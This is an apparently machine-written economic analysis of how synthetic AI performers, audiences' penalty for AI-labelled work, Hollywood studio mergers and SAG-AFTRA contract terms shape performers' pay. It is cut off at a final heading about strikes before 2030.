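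AI-generated tracks get 1 to 3 percent of Deezer's streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, with play counts manipulated, usually to collect royalties. If the fraud rate is still that high, genuine plays of AI music make up 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. Deezer pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent, so AI music has probably taken little money from human musicians there so far. A study for CISAC, which represents royalty societies for songwriters and other creators, forecasts that nearly 25 percent of creators' revenues will be at risk by 2028.

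The low share of streams doesn't prove that listeners dislike AI songs, because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations and a new song by any unknown artist, human or AI, competes with decades of familiar music. Some AI acts have found audiences. The Velvet Sundown had about a million plays on Spotify before the public learned that the band was AI-generated. Breaking Rust, an AI-generated country singer, topped a Billboard chart of country downloads in November 2025, though a few thousand sales can be enough to top that chart.

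Many people also listen to AI music without realising it. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that, of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 percent had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey itself, which covered 9,000 people in eight countries, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had no such tracks. The gap is large, although the two groups differ and one track is a tiny part of most collections.

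In an earlier Deezer survey, 97 percent of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. A listener guessing at random would classify all three correctly one time in eight, so the AI songs probably misled many listeners. But Deezer chose the songs, and it benefits when people can't detect AI music because it sells software that does.

Background music is easier to replace than a favourite singer, because the buyer may only want a certain mood. *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media* compared people who watched the same videos with different soundtracks. They found the AI-generated music more arousing but less familiar than the human-composed music. People care more about who made the music when they follow the artist. In the 2026 Deezer survey, 54 percent considered it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track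 with little human involvement.

The table shows roughly where each kind of work falls in the bargaining example. These placements are judgements, and those for dubbing and modelling rest on only a few cases.

| Kind of work | Synthetic performer compared with the usual human replacement | Likely effect in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in a major film | Worse | Little effect on stars' pay |
| Lead in a cheap phone serial | Good enough for some producers | Actors lose parts |
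| Crowd scenes | Cheaper, and good enough in some shots | Extras lose days of work |
| Routine narration and dubbing | Cheaper, but uneven | A credible threat that can hold down fees |
| Voice of a famous character | Worse | Little |
| Unknown model in a photograph | About as good | Lower fees or lost jobs |
| Background music | About as good, and cheaper | Lower fees or lost commissions |
| Songs by an artist with a following | Worse | Little |

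### How much does the AI label cost?

A synthetic performer in a leading role would be hard to keep secret, so its value depends on how viewers react when they know it is synthetic. Researchers study such reactions by showing people the same work with different labels.

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran the largest set of these experiments, with about 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants rated poems or stories written by ChatGPT. Some were told that ChatGPT wrote them, while others were led to believe that a person did. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 percent across 16 experiments. The researchers tried making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty.

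Two experiments in the study's *Online Appendix* give some clues about the cause. In one, with 2,753 people, the AI label also made the text seem less authentic and seem to have taken less work, and either difference could statistically account for the lower ratings. In the other, with 2,739 people, the label lowered ratings of enjoyment and creativity less when the characters were aliens instead of humans. Audiences might similarly resist synthetic performers less as monsters and robots than as characters in a family drama.

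*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) suggests that the penalty for AI-labelled work may partly be a bonus for human work. In the experiment, 178 people rated music that the researchers labelled as a soundtrack, labelled as AI-generated or left unlabelled. Average liking was 3.15 with the soundtrack label, 2.87 with the AI label and 2.89 with no label. The gap between the two labels is about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Liking was almost the same with the AI label as with no label, so a company could not have closed the gap by hiding the music's origin and would have had to credit a human. Ratings of the music's emotional intensity did not differ significantly.

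People also tend to assume that a human made the things they like. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 32 of the 34 listeners who preferred a calm AI track to a human one thought a human had made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes the same tendency with pictures. People may like a work more because they believe a human made it, or they may believe a human made it because they like it. In the second case, learning that AI made the work might not reduce its appeal much.

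Even a small penalty could matter to a studio, because most of a film's costs stay the same when fewer people watch it. Suppose a film with a synthetic lead brings in 150 and costs 70, for a profit of 80. If the label cut revenue by 6.2 percent, profit would fall by about 9, to 71. With one studio bidding, the human star's pay would rise from 15 to nearly 20. If a better synthetic performer raised the film's profit to 95 before the penalty, the penalty would reduce it to about 85. The star would then keep a part she would otherwise have lost, though she would earn only about 13.

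This is only an illustration, because it uses ratings rather than ticket sales. The experiments also used texts, music and pictures, and none had people watch a feature-length film. The penalty could be larger for film stars, since fans also enjoy following a real person's life.

### Will audiences get used to it?

Better AI writing has not so far removed the penalty for being labeled as AI. In their early experiments, Raj and colleagues used poems and prose from an older version of ChatGPT, and some of the results were weak. When they switched to stories from GPT-4, which they considered better, the AI label lowered ratings of creativity, quality and enjoyment. A synthetic performer can still improve enough to outweigh a penalty of a few percent.

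Familiarity with AI may not reduce the penalty for work labelled as AI-generated either. The first version of *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reported that the label had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories. The penalty became clearer in later experiments, and Raj, Berg and Seamans suggest that the novelty of ChatGPT may have worn off. The early and later experiments used different texts, so this comparison is weak.

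A more recent study, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), found no reliable penalty for an AI label. In it, 254 people read a story of about 200 words with a human label, an AI label or no author. The labels made little difference to enjoyment or perceived creativity, although people thought the "human" stories had taken much longer to write. But with about 85 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 6 percent. People with a more positive attitude to AI were more willing to recommend the stories with the AI label, so a shift in public opinion could change how readers respond to it.

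The share of Americans who consider AI a valuable tool for making music fell by 17 percentage points in a year, to 37 percent, according to Wendel. But over the same year, the share of people across the eight countries surveyed who had used AI at least a few times rose by 12 points, to 84 percent.

Familiarity with one synthetic performer might affect audiences differently from familiarity with AI in general. Hatsune Miku's fans have always known that her voice comes from software, and they have followed her for almost twenty years. If Adler's theory of stardom is right, an AI label might matter less for a famous persona than for an anonymous story. But a studio would first have to make the persona famous, while the penalty from the label was still at its largest.

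### What are awards worth?

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences has limited the value of a synthetic lead to a prestigious film. Hannan explains that under its recent rules, only acting demonstrably performed by humans is eligible for an Oscar. The Academy can also ask filmmakers how they used AI, which makes it riskier to pass off a synthetic performance as human.

Suppose the synthetic performer's value of 80 had included 6 in expected earnings from the chance of an acting award. The rule would cut that value to 74 and raise the star's pay from 15 to 18. The rule changes nothing for an action film with no chance of an acting award. Even for serious films the effect may often be small, since the research on star power found no clear box-office gain from actors known mainly for artistic success.

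Hannan recommends similar rules for the Golden Globes, the Emmys and the British film awards. But acting awards go mostly to people in large roles, and studios can most easily use synthetic performers in small ones, so an actor could still win an Oscar for a film in which software generated the whole crowd behind her.

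## Does it matter how few companies hire performers and supply AI?

If synthetic performers become good enough for leading parts, somebody will collect the extra profit. In the running example, that profit is 20, because a film makes 80 with a synthetic lead and 60 with the usual human replacement. It might go to the studios and streaming services that hire performers, the platforms that a film needs to reach its audience, or the suppliers of the AI models that generate video, voices and music. Who gets it depends largely on how many rivals each of them has.

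Suppose many studios and many AI suppliers compete, but every film must be released through a single streaming service. The service can pay each studio just enough to make the film worthwhile, and keep the 20. If streaming services compete but only one supplier makes convincing AI performers, that supplier can charge nearly 20. If streaming services and AI suppliers both compete but there are few studios, the studios keep the 20.

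| Where there are few companies | Who gets most of the 20 | Effect on a human star |
|---|---|---|
| Studios | Studios | She has few bidders and a cheap substitute |
| Platforms | Platforms | The platform may also take part of what she adds |
| AI suppliers | Suppliers | She loses least, because the substitute is expensive |
| Nowhere | Audiences | Studios still bid for whatever she adds |

Some companies are in more than one of these markets. Netflix hires actors and owns the platform that shows their films, while Google owns YouTube and also makes video models.

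### A merger of two big employers

Hollywood lost a major employer on October 6, 2026, when Paramount completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery to form a company called Skydance. In *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*, Grantham-Philips (2026) puts the price at $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion including debt. Netflix had agreed in December 2025 to buy Warner's studio and streaming business but withdrew after Paramount raised its offer, so Warner would probably have stopped bidding independently for talent under either buyer.

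The Justice Department decided in June 2026 not to oppose the Paramount-Warner merger. Twelve states and the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, sued in July and settled in September in return for promises about film spending and jobs. Grantham-Philips and Sisak (2026) report in *States settle lawsuit over Paramount-Warner merger* that the states' prosecutors still opposed the merger. The Guild did too, but it lacked the resources to continue without the states, according to Fuster (2026) in *WGA Settles Paramount Merger Lawsuit for 5-Year CBS Layoff Pause*.

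California estimated that Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery together had about 27 percent of the market for widely released films and more than 30 percent of expected blockbusters, PYMNTS reports. The states suing to block the merger also claimed that it would leave four distributors in control of over 90 percent of the films expected to earn the most (Axios, *States file lawsuit to block Paramount Skydance-Warner Bros. Discovery merger*, 2026).

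Hollywood was also highly concentrated in the 1930s. *Disrupted Paydays* (Sanson, 2025) reports that the 1948 ruling against the studios did not prevent later mergers, and that six conglomerates eventually collected more than 85 percent of the world's film revenue.

### Measuring concentration

Economists and regulators often summarise a market with the *Herfindahl index*, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. If four companies have 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market, the index is:

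30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 2,600

If the two smaller companies merge, it becomes:

30² + 30² + 40² = 3,400

The increase of 800 is twice the product of the two merging shares, 2 × 20 × 20. A market with one company scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and a merger is presumed harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800.

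For actors, the relevant market share is each company's share of hiring. The closest figures are for writers and come from the Writers Guild of America's *Complaint* (2026). In the table, an "overall deal" is a contract that pays a television writer to work for only one studio for a set period.

| Writers' work | Warner | Paramount | Together | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
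| Films expected to earn most, 2021–24 | 27% | 7% | 35% | 1,765 | 2,172 |
| Television series, 2022–25 | 16% | 20% | 36% | 1,951 | 2,596 |
| Overall deals, 2021–24 | 21% | 17% | 38% | 1,769 | 2,496 |

(The film shares don't quite add up because of rounding.)

All three rows are well past the guidelines' thresholds. But the Guild chose these markets to stop the merger, and no court tested its figures at trial. The television rows count only seven large studios, so each studio's share is bigger than it would be if every employer were counted. Shares also change a lot from year to year, since one hit can move them. Truth on the Market's *Paramount’s Mission* (2026), a commentary on the deal, calls this a "shaky foundation" for judging lasting power, though it takes the argument about labour more seriously.

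The Department of Justice saw a more open industry. Besides the old studios, it listed Amazon MGM, Lionsgate, A24, NEON and Blumhouse as competitors, and noted that Netflix and Apple had begun releasing films in cinemas. An actor can work for any of these, although few of them make many films with the budgets typical of a star's films.

### When does losing one bidder matter?

In the running example, a star needs only two identical bidders to get her full 40, so a merger that reduced five identical studios to four would not lower her pay.

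Real studios value the same star differently, so it matters which of them merge. Suppose five studios would pay at most 40, 36, 30, 22 and 15 for a star. The top bidder has to beat an offer of 36, and under the equal-split rule she gets 38. If the top two merge, the next best offer is 30 and she gets 35. If any other two merge, she still gets 38. There are ten possible pairs, so a merger between two studios picked at random has only a one in ten chance of lowering her pay.

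The merger could hurt a performer much more if fewer studios wanted to hire her. If the two studios most eager to hire her were the only ones interested, their merger would cut her pay from 38 to 25.

David Koepp, who wrote *Jurassic Park*, described a loss of this kind after Disney bought Fox in 2019. Disney had little use for the original thrillers and mid-budget dramas that Fox used to buy, so writers stopped offering them there. "The buyer that Fox represented did not migrate to Disney. It disappeared," he said in a statement quoted in the Writers Guild of America's *WGA Files Lawsuit to Block Paramount-Warner Bros. Discovery Merger* (2026). Koepp was supporting the lawsuit, but his account explains how a merger can affect some people and not others in the same job.

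Synthetic performers change what a star has to lose from a merger. The table gives her pay with two identical studios and after they merge:

| | Two studios | One studio |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic performers | 40 | 25 |
| Each studio owns one worth 80 | 20 | 15 |

The merger costs the star 15 without synthetic performers and only 5 with them, because they have already eliminated much of her rent. A studio with good synthetic performers therefore has less reason to buy a rival just to save on stars. The merger might still be profitable because, with fewer studios, price competition is less likely to erode the profit from synthetic performers.

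The Department of Justice rejected the argument about labour because it did not expect the merged company to produce less, and a company's output largely determines how many people it needs. This reasoning applies better to jobs than to pay. In the example, the merged studio makes the same film with the same star but pays her 15 less.

Mergers may also reduce output. According to the Writers Guild of America, Disney and Fox's main film label together averaged 25.6 wide releases a year before they merged and 12.6 afterwards, excluding the pandemic years. The Justice Department replied that the pandemic changed what studios made and what audiences watched, and that Disney's total spending on films and series rose substantially afterwards. Excluding the pandemic years doesn't remove the pandemic's lasting effect on cinemas, so the drop is weak evidence that mergers reduce output.

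### When the employer also owns the platform

Television has more big employers than film, but many of them now prefer to buy programmes from their own studios. Shawn Ryan, who created *The Shield*, had an overall deal with Sony, which owns no broadcast network or major general streaming service and used to sell its shows to other companies' networks. By the end of his deal, he said, Sony had told its writers that it wouldn't try to sell dramas to the four main networks, except in special low-cost cases.

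Mike Schur, who created *The Good Place*, thinks having fewer independent buyers has changed what studios will pay for exclusivity. Studios once offered overall deals because a writer could otherwise take the next show to a competitor. Now they can often keep the writer without paying for exclusivity. The result is a little like the studios' truce of 1931, but it doesn't require the studios to agree to anything.

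Skydance now owns both Paramount+ and HBO Max. Before the merger, a producer with a finished series could try to get the two services to bid against each other, whoever was in the cast. But each of the three largest streaming services has more subscribers than either of these two had, and the Department of Justice expects the merged company to compete more strongly with those three. That could help producers if it leads the larger services to pay more for programmes.

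Studios also bargain with cinemas. The states' *Paramount Complaint* (NAAG, 2026) describes negotiations over the split of ticket revenue, minimum ticket prices and how long a film plays only in cinemas. A larger distributor may get better terms from cinemas. Its stars could share the gain, but only if another studio could make them a similar offer.

### What happens to pay when employers are few?

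In *Labor Market Concentration*, Azar, Marinescu and Steinbaum (2022) used job advertisements on CareerBuilder to calculate the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, for more than 8,000 local US markets, each covering one occupation in one area. Advertised pay was about 5 percent lower when a market moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile of concentration. The estimated drop was 17 percent when they used only changes in concentration that matched changes in the same occupation elsewhere, which are less likely to have local causes.

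Even this second estimate may not isolate employers' power. A national decline in an occupation both reduces the number of firms advertising jobs and lowers pay. Workers can also change occupation, which makes some markets less concentrated than they look. Schubert, Stansbury and Taska accounted for this and found that concentration hurts workers most when their occupation is hard to leave.

Mergers allow a clearer comparison of pay before and after the number of employers falls. *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (Prager and Schmitt, 2021) compared pay at American hospitals in areas with and without local hospital mergers. After the quarter of mergers that raised concentration most, nurses and pharmacy workers earned 6.8 percent less within four years than they otherwise would have, and skilled hospital staff in non-medical jobs earned 4 percent less. There was no clear effect on pay for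 cleaners and cafeteria workers, who can do the same job for other kinds of employer, or for any group after mergers that raised concentration less.

They also looked at hospitals that merged with distant ones. New managers might cut pay after any merger, but only a merger of local rivals reduces a nurse's choice of employers. Pay growth did not slow after the distant mergers, so market power is the most likely explanation for the slowdown after local ones.

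Film actors are more like the nurses than the cleaners, because few other industries would pay much for their skills. Strong unions reduced the effect in hospitals, and the actors' union may similarly protect people paid near its minimum rates. It can't do as much for the part of their pay that stars negotiate themselves.

Book publishing is a closer comparison in that respect, since well-known authors also have agents and negotiate individually. In 2022 a federal court stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster, partly because it expected the merger to lower authors' advances. That prediction was never tested, because the merger didn't happen.

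### Can labour's share fall without anyone losing power?

Workers' share of a country's income can shrink even if no employer pays its own workers a smaller share. Autor, Dorn, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, argue that technology and wider markets have helped the most productive firms win customers. These firms tend to spend a smaller share of what they earn on labour, so the average share across firms falls as they grow.

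Suppose one firm pays 70 percent of its income to workers and a more productive one pays 50 percent. If the firms have equal incomes, workers get 60 percent overall. If the second firm grows to 80 percent of their combined income, workers get 54 percent, though neither firm has changed the share it pays.

Autor and colleagues found in US census data from 1982 to 2012 that labour's share fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated, mainly because business moved to firms with low labour shares. A studio with a good library of synthetic performers could have the same effect on film, because it would spend less on actors for each dollar it earned and could take audiences from studios that relied on people.

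Other economists give market power a larger role. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that American firms' average prices rose from 21 percent above the cost of making one more unit in 1980 to 61 percent above it by 2016. On this view, large firms both win customers with better products and charge them more.

James Traina objected that this leaves out most spending on marketing and management. When he counted that spending as a running cost, much of the rise disappeared. The choice matters a lot for film, because marketing a big film can cost as much as making it.

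The fall in labour's share is disputed. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) attributes the whole decline in the United States to how national accounts treat software, research and artistic works. Statisticians now count making a film as investment and the income it later brings in as a return on capital, so labour's measured share can fall without anyone in the film taking a pay cut.

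### Could cheap AI help small producers instead?

If software replaces expensive sets, crowds and effects, a small company might be able to make a film that once required a studio. It would then need a star and would bid for one.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026) make a general argument in *The Headless Firm* that AI might favour small companies. Firms do many things themselves because coordinating outsiders is difficult. If 20 suppliers each had to make their work fit with every other supplier's, they would have 190 connections to maintain, compared with 20 if they all followed one standard. AI agents could translate between suppliers and make such standards easier to use, so a small company could assemble specialists for each job.

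This depends on how hard it is to check the combined work. Klein and Wieczorek's condition is that the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of suppliers involved. A film may be a difficult case because somebody has to check the parts against one another. If one supplier makes a face, another the voice and a third the lighting, each can be good on its own and the scene can still look wrong.

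Klein and Wieczorek also acknowledge that AI could favour large companies by lowering their internal coordination costs, and that industries with high capital costs or strong network effects might become more concentrated. Their argument is theoretical, and they founded a company that sells infrastructure for this way of working.

If small producers did appear, they could raise a star's pay without ever hiring her. In the earlier example, a single studio pays her 25. If AI lets a small producer make a film that would earn 50 with her and 20 with an unknown, the producer will bid up to 30 for her. That offer becomes her fallback, and the studio now pays her 35.

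The result reverses if AI can also replace the star. Suppose both companies have a synthetic lead, and the studio's film would earn 80 with it and the small producer's 40. The small producer will now bid only 10 for the star, no more than she can earn outside film, and the studio pays her 15. Cheap AI therefore helps a performer most when it can replace all the other workers but not her.

Some signs suggest that newer studios can compete. The Department of Justice pointed to recent successes such as Amazon MGM's *Project Hail Mary* and A24's *Backrooms*. But Amazon is not a small producer, and these films don't show that AI was the deciding factor.

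AI also does less to reduce the cost of finding an audience. The Writers Guild of America notes that worldwide marketing for the biggest films often costs at least as much as production, and that no new major studio has entered the market in about ten years. If a film costs 100 to make and 100 to market, halving the production cost saves only a quarter of the total. In music, AI has already made production almost free, and most of the new tracks have hardly any listeners.

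### How much could AI suppliers charge?

A supplier can charge only for what its model does better than the next best one. If a studio's film would earn 80 with a synthetic performer from a closed model and 76 with one from a free model, the closed model is worth at most 4 to the studio, ignoring the cost of running either model.

Some companies publish free alternatives called *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models on average, and the gap has remained narrow. A studio that can wait a few months for an open-weight model has little reason to pay a very high price for a closed one.

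That estimate is mainly about language models, but a synthetic actor also needs video and a voice. A small lag in general ability might still be obvious on a cinema screen. Developers can also stop publishing their models, and somebody has to supply the computing power to run them. Klein and Wieczorek think a few firms could win most of the business in both AI development and cloud computing.

### Which signs would settle it?

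The Skydance merger could provide a test like the one in hospitals. Researchers could compare pay on the kinds of project that both Paramount and Warner used to bid for with pay on the kinds that only one of them bid for. If losing a bidder matters, pay should grow more slowly in the first group. The researchers would need data from agents or studios, because union minimums leave out most of what a star earns.

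The number of films is easier to track. Warner released 11 in 2025 and Paramount released 9, and together they promised at least 30 a year. Meeting that promise would weaken the case that the merger eliminates jobs, but it would be little evidence of how the merger affects pay.

If AI suppliers are gaining power, their fees should rise well above the cost of running the models, and studios should find it hard to switch suppliers. If platforms are gaining power, producers should get a smaller share of what viewers and advertisers pay, even as films become cheaper to make. If small producers are gaining power, their share of viewing and revenue should grow, not just the number of titles they release, and stars should be able to use offers from these producers to get more from the big studios.

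Falling pay alone would not prove that employers had become more powerful. Sanson argues that Hollywood's current pay crisis has deeper causes than studios taking more from workers. Actors and writers got used to what the industry could pay during a long boom, but the industry now competes with games and social media and has lost much of the income it earned from selling the same film repeatedly. If revenue fell by a fifth, their pay could fall by a fifth too without their share changing.

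## What protection have performers won through their unions?

A union can ask a studio to give up synthetic performers on better terms than an unknown actor can, because it bargains for most of the actors the studio might hire, while an actor who asks alone will probably lose the part to someone who doesn't. SAG-AFTRA negotiates film and television contracts with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the big studios and streaming services, and has separate contracts for commercials, video games and animation. Since 2023 it has used these contracts to limit the use of AI, with more success on digital replicas than on synthetic performers.

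### The 2023 contract

Actors stopped work for nearly four months in 2023, partly over AI. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), which sets out the settlement, requires a studio to get an actor's consent before scanning her to make a replica. The studio must get consent again to use the replica in new material, unless the scene stays substantially as scripted, performed or recorded. It must also give her a "reasonably specific description" of what the replica will do.

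If the replica performs scenes that the actor would otherwise have performed in person, the studio estimates how many days she would have worked and pays her for them. An actor who earns $1,500 a day, works one day and has a replica that does another four days' work would get $7,500 in all. Well-paid film actors on flat fees don't get these extra payments, so the right to refuse consent is worth more to them.

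To use the replica in a different film, the studio must get the actor's consent again and negotiate a separate fee. It generally can't get this consent when it first hires the actor, when a newcomer would be most tempted to agree to anything.

The terms on synthetic performers were much weaker. A studio that used one in place of a union performer had to notify SAG-AFTRA and give it a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The words "if any" allowed for no payment at all. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) listed the studios' ability to create synthetic performers as a key area that the contract did not address beyond these requirements.

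The contract was stricter about prompts that named real people. If a producer asked an AI system for one actor's eyes and another's mouth, and viewers could recognise both, the producer needed consent from both actors. But a studio with a synthetic performer that resembled nobody could still threaten to use it in place of a star. In the running example, the studio's fallback would have stayed close to 80 and the star's pay close to 15.

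### Advertisers accept a charge

The 2025 commercials contract restricts advertisers' use of synthetic performers and sets fees for some uses. SAG-AFTRA (2025) negotiated it with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies. Advertisers may not use a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". When one appears in a commercial with at least one human in a principal on-camera part, the advertiser owes 1.5 times the session fee (the minimum payment for making a commercial), plus pension and health contributions on that amount. The advertiser also owes any fees that a human on minimum rates would have earned when the commercial ran.

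The wording is somewhat unclear about whether advertisers owe all this only if they break the rule against economising. But Marcus, Isselin and Faro (2025), in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age*, describe the charge as due whenever a synthetic performer appears alongside a human. They worked on the deal for the advertisers, who had reason to prefer the narrower reading. The money goes to the union's benefit plans, not to an individual performer.

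Suppose the session fee is $800 and contributions are 20 percent, about the rate for advertisers that the Committee represents. A human performer then costs $960 for the session, while a synthetic one costs $1,440 before the advertiser has paid for any software. The advertiser would owe fees for running the commercial in either case. Using a synthetic performer might still save it money on travel, make-up and studio time.

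The charge does little for celebrities, because it depends on minimum rates. An advertiser that replaced a star paid $1 million would owe no more than for replacing an unknown. The contract also sets no charge for a commercial in which every performer is synthetic, so the advertiser and the union have to negotiate the contribution, "if any".

Advertisers also agreed not to train generative AI on performers' work in commercials without the union's consent. The studios have not accepted as strong a rule for films.

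### Voices in games and cartoons

Video game voice actors also went on strike, largely over AI, before winning the right in 2025 to suspend consent during future strikes. In commercials, consent is suspended automatically.

Actors in cartoons often invent a voice for a character. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television terms covered replicas that audiences could recognise as the actor, so a studio might have argued that a clone of a cartoon character's voice was not a replica of anyone. In its next animation agreement, the union therefore won coverage for replicas that don't sound like the actor's natural voice. The agreement also defined "voice actor" to include only humans.

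The 2026 animation agreement keeps these terms and adds the gains from that year's film and television contract (Lang, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*). Members approved it on October 29 with about 95 percent of the vote, and it runs until June 30, 2030 (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

### The "Tilly tax"

For the 2026 film and television contract, SAG-AFTRA wanted a levy on synthetic performers, which people in the industry nicknamed the "Tilly tax" after Tilly Norwood. A production that used a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund the amount it would otherwise have paid a union member to play the part. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said, "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans" (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*).

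The studios refused, saying their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. TheWrap notes that the studios have always been reluctant to write contract terms for technology without an established pattern of use, and that this reluctance helped cause the 2023 strike.

If the studios really had no plans to use synthetic performers, they would have had nothing to pay. But a levy can cost a studio money without ever falling due. In the running example, a studio with a synthetic performer worth 80 pays the star 15. If using the synthetic performer meant paying a levy of 20, the studio would be left with 60, the same as with the human replacement. The star's pay would then be:

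10 + ½ × (100 − 60 − 10) = 25

The studio hires the star, so it never pays the levy, but it earns 10 less than it would have without the levy. The star regains all the pay she had lost because of the synthetic performer. This gives studios a reason to oppose the levy even if they expect to keep casting humans. They may also have been unwilling to set a price before they knew what they would be paying for.

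Each dollar of levy up to 20 adds 50 cents to the star's pay. Raising the levy above 20 adds nothing more, because the studio can threaten to use the human replacement instead. If two studios each owned a synthetic performer, a levy of 20 would raise her pay from 20 to 40.

The levy's effect on stars therefore depends on how it measures what a human would have earned. If it used the star's own fee of 25, it would restore her pay in full. If it used a union minimum of, say, $100,000 for the part, it would add only $50,000 to her pay.

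A levy based on minimum rates could do much more for extras. In the earlier example, a crowd cost $50,000 a day to hire and $25,000 to generate. If wages made up $30,000 of the hiring cost, a levy of the same amount would raise the cost of the AI crowd to $55,000, and the studio would hire people.

A levy can also keep a human in a part that software would fill more profitably. In the earlier case of a synthetic performer worth 95, replacing the star raised the combined earnings of star and studio from 100 to 105. With a levy of 20, she would keep the part and earn 17.5, but their combined earnings would stay at 100.

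### What the union accepted instead

Negotiations began on February 9, 2026, and ended in a deal on May 2, according to the AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) gives the terms. A "Synthetic" is a digital asset made with generative AI that meets four conditions:

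- The producer has not hired a human performer for the role.
- The producer intends the asset to give the clear impression of being a human performer, and it does.
- It is not recognisable as any identifiable human performer.
- No human provides its voice.

The studios accepted "a principle strongly favoring human performances" and agreed that humans would continue to do the work the contract covers. They also said they do not intend to use a Synthetic in a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. The producer must show this value compared with both a human performer and a digital replica.

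A producer that wants to use a Synthetic must notify the union and bargain with it on a strict schedule. If the producer breaks any of these commitments, SAG-AFTRA can take the dispute to arbitration, where a private decision-maker rules instead of a court. The union can seek damages greater than a human would have earned in the part. If damages could not exceed those earnings, a studio that expected to lose only some of its cases could save money by breaking the rules.

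The new contract strengthens the rules on replicas too. A replica a studio makes from ordinary film footage now has the same protection as one made from a scan. If an actor supplies her own replica, the studio must pay at least the minimum day rate, plus residuals (payments for later showings of the film) where a human performance would have earned them. From July 2027, studios will also need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica.

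During a strike, a studio can't use an actor's replica in any way that requires her consent if she could have refused to do the work herself. The published terms contain no similar ban on synthetic performers, which could weaken a strike more than replicas could.

The studios also promised to tell the union when they license performances for AI training, and to meet with it on request to discuss the licence, including any payment. This applies only if an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and uses the performances to train a generative AI system that it sells to the public. A studio that trained a private system on its own film library would not have to give this notice, even though that is one obvious way to build a synthetic performer it could own.

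### A certain charge or an uncertain award

Arbitration raises a star's pay if it makes the studio expect to earn less from the synthetic performer. Suppose the studio has a one in four chance of having to pay damages of 20. The expected cost is 5, which lowers the studio's fallback from 80 to 75. The table compares this with a levy and with other possible awards. The chances and amounts are invented.

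| What the studio would face | Expected cost | Studio's fallback | Star's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 80 | 15 |
| A levy of 20 | 20 | 60 | 25 |
| A one in four chance of paying 20 | 5 | 75 | 17.5 |
| The same, plus a delay that costs 2 | 7 | 73 | 18.5 |
| A one in two chance of paying 40 | 20 | 60 | 25 |

At odds of one in four, damages would have to reach 80 to match the levy. An arbitrator seems unlikely to award everything the film would earn.

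Crabtree-Ireland argues that "uncertainty is itself a deterrent", because a studio can't know whether an arbitrator will accept its case. He also expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit around bookings for sets, crew and actors. The delay makes it harder for a studio to threaten a star with immediate replacement by a synthetic performer.

A small producer with one film might fear a bad award more than its average cost suggests. A large studio could probably tolerate the risk because it can spread its losses over many films. The uncertainty should also shrink after the first few cases. If the studios win those, stars could lose most of this protection, whereas a levy would not weaken in this way.

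### What counts as "significant additional value"?

According to TheWrap, the union and the studios did not agree on a definition of additional value. A crucial unsettled question is whether saving money counts. Suppose a film would take in 90 with either a human or a synthetic performer, but would cost 30 to make with the human and 10 with the synthetic one. The studio gains 20 by using the synthetic performer, although audiences like the film no better. Under the commercials contract, this would look like a use for reasons of economy. A film studio could argue that the savings are additional value, although the words "to the motion picture" suggest that the value should appear in the film itself.

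Crabtree-Ireland answers that the comparison with replicas rules out most excuses for using synthetic performers. Producers usually say they need one for something too dangerous or physically impossible for a human. But a replica of a union member could do the same thing, and the producer would need the member's consent and have to pay her. He sees very little difference between what the two can do. RedShark News reports that union leaders expect the test and the threat of arbitration to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases.

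That argument protects human employment better than it protects a star's pay. A studio could avoid the test by using a replica of an unknown actor. If the film would earn 80 with that replica and the unknown charged 1, the studio's fallback would be 79 and the star would get 15.5. The studio could also hire an unknown to voice an invented face, which would then not count as a Synthetic under the definition. Either way, a human would get paid and might ask for much more after a hit, but the star would already have lost most of her rent.

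The test may also become easier to pass as the technology improves. A synthetic performer that audiences love would threaten a star more than a dull synthetic performer would, and its owner would have a better case that it adds significant value.

### No strike before 2030

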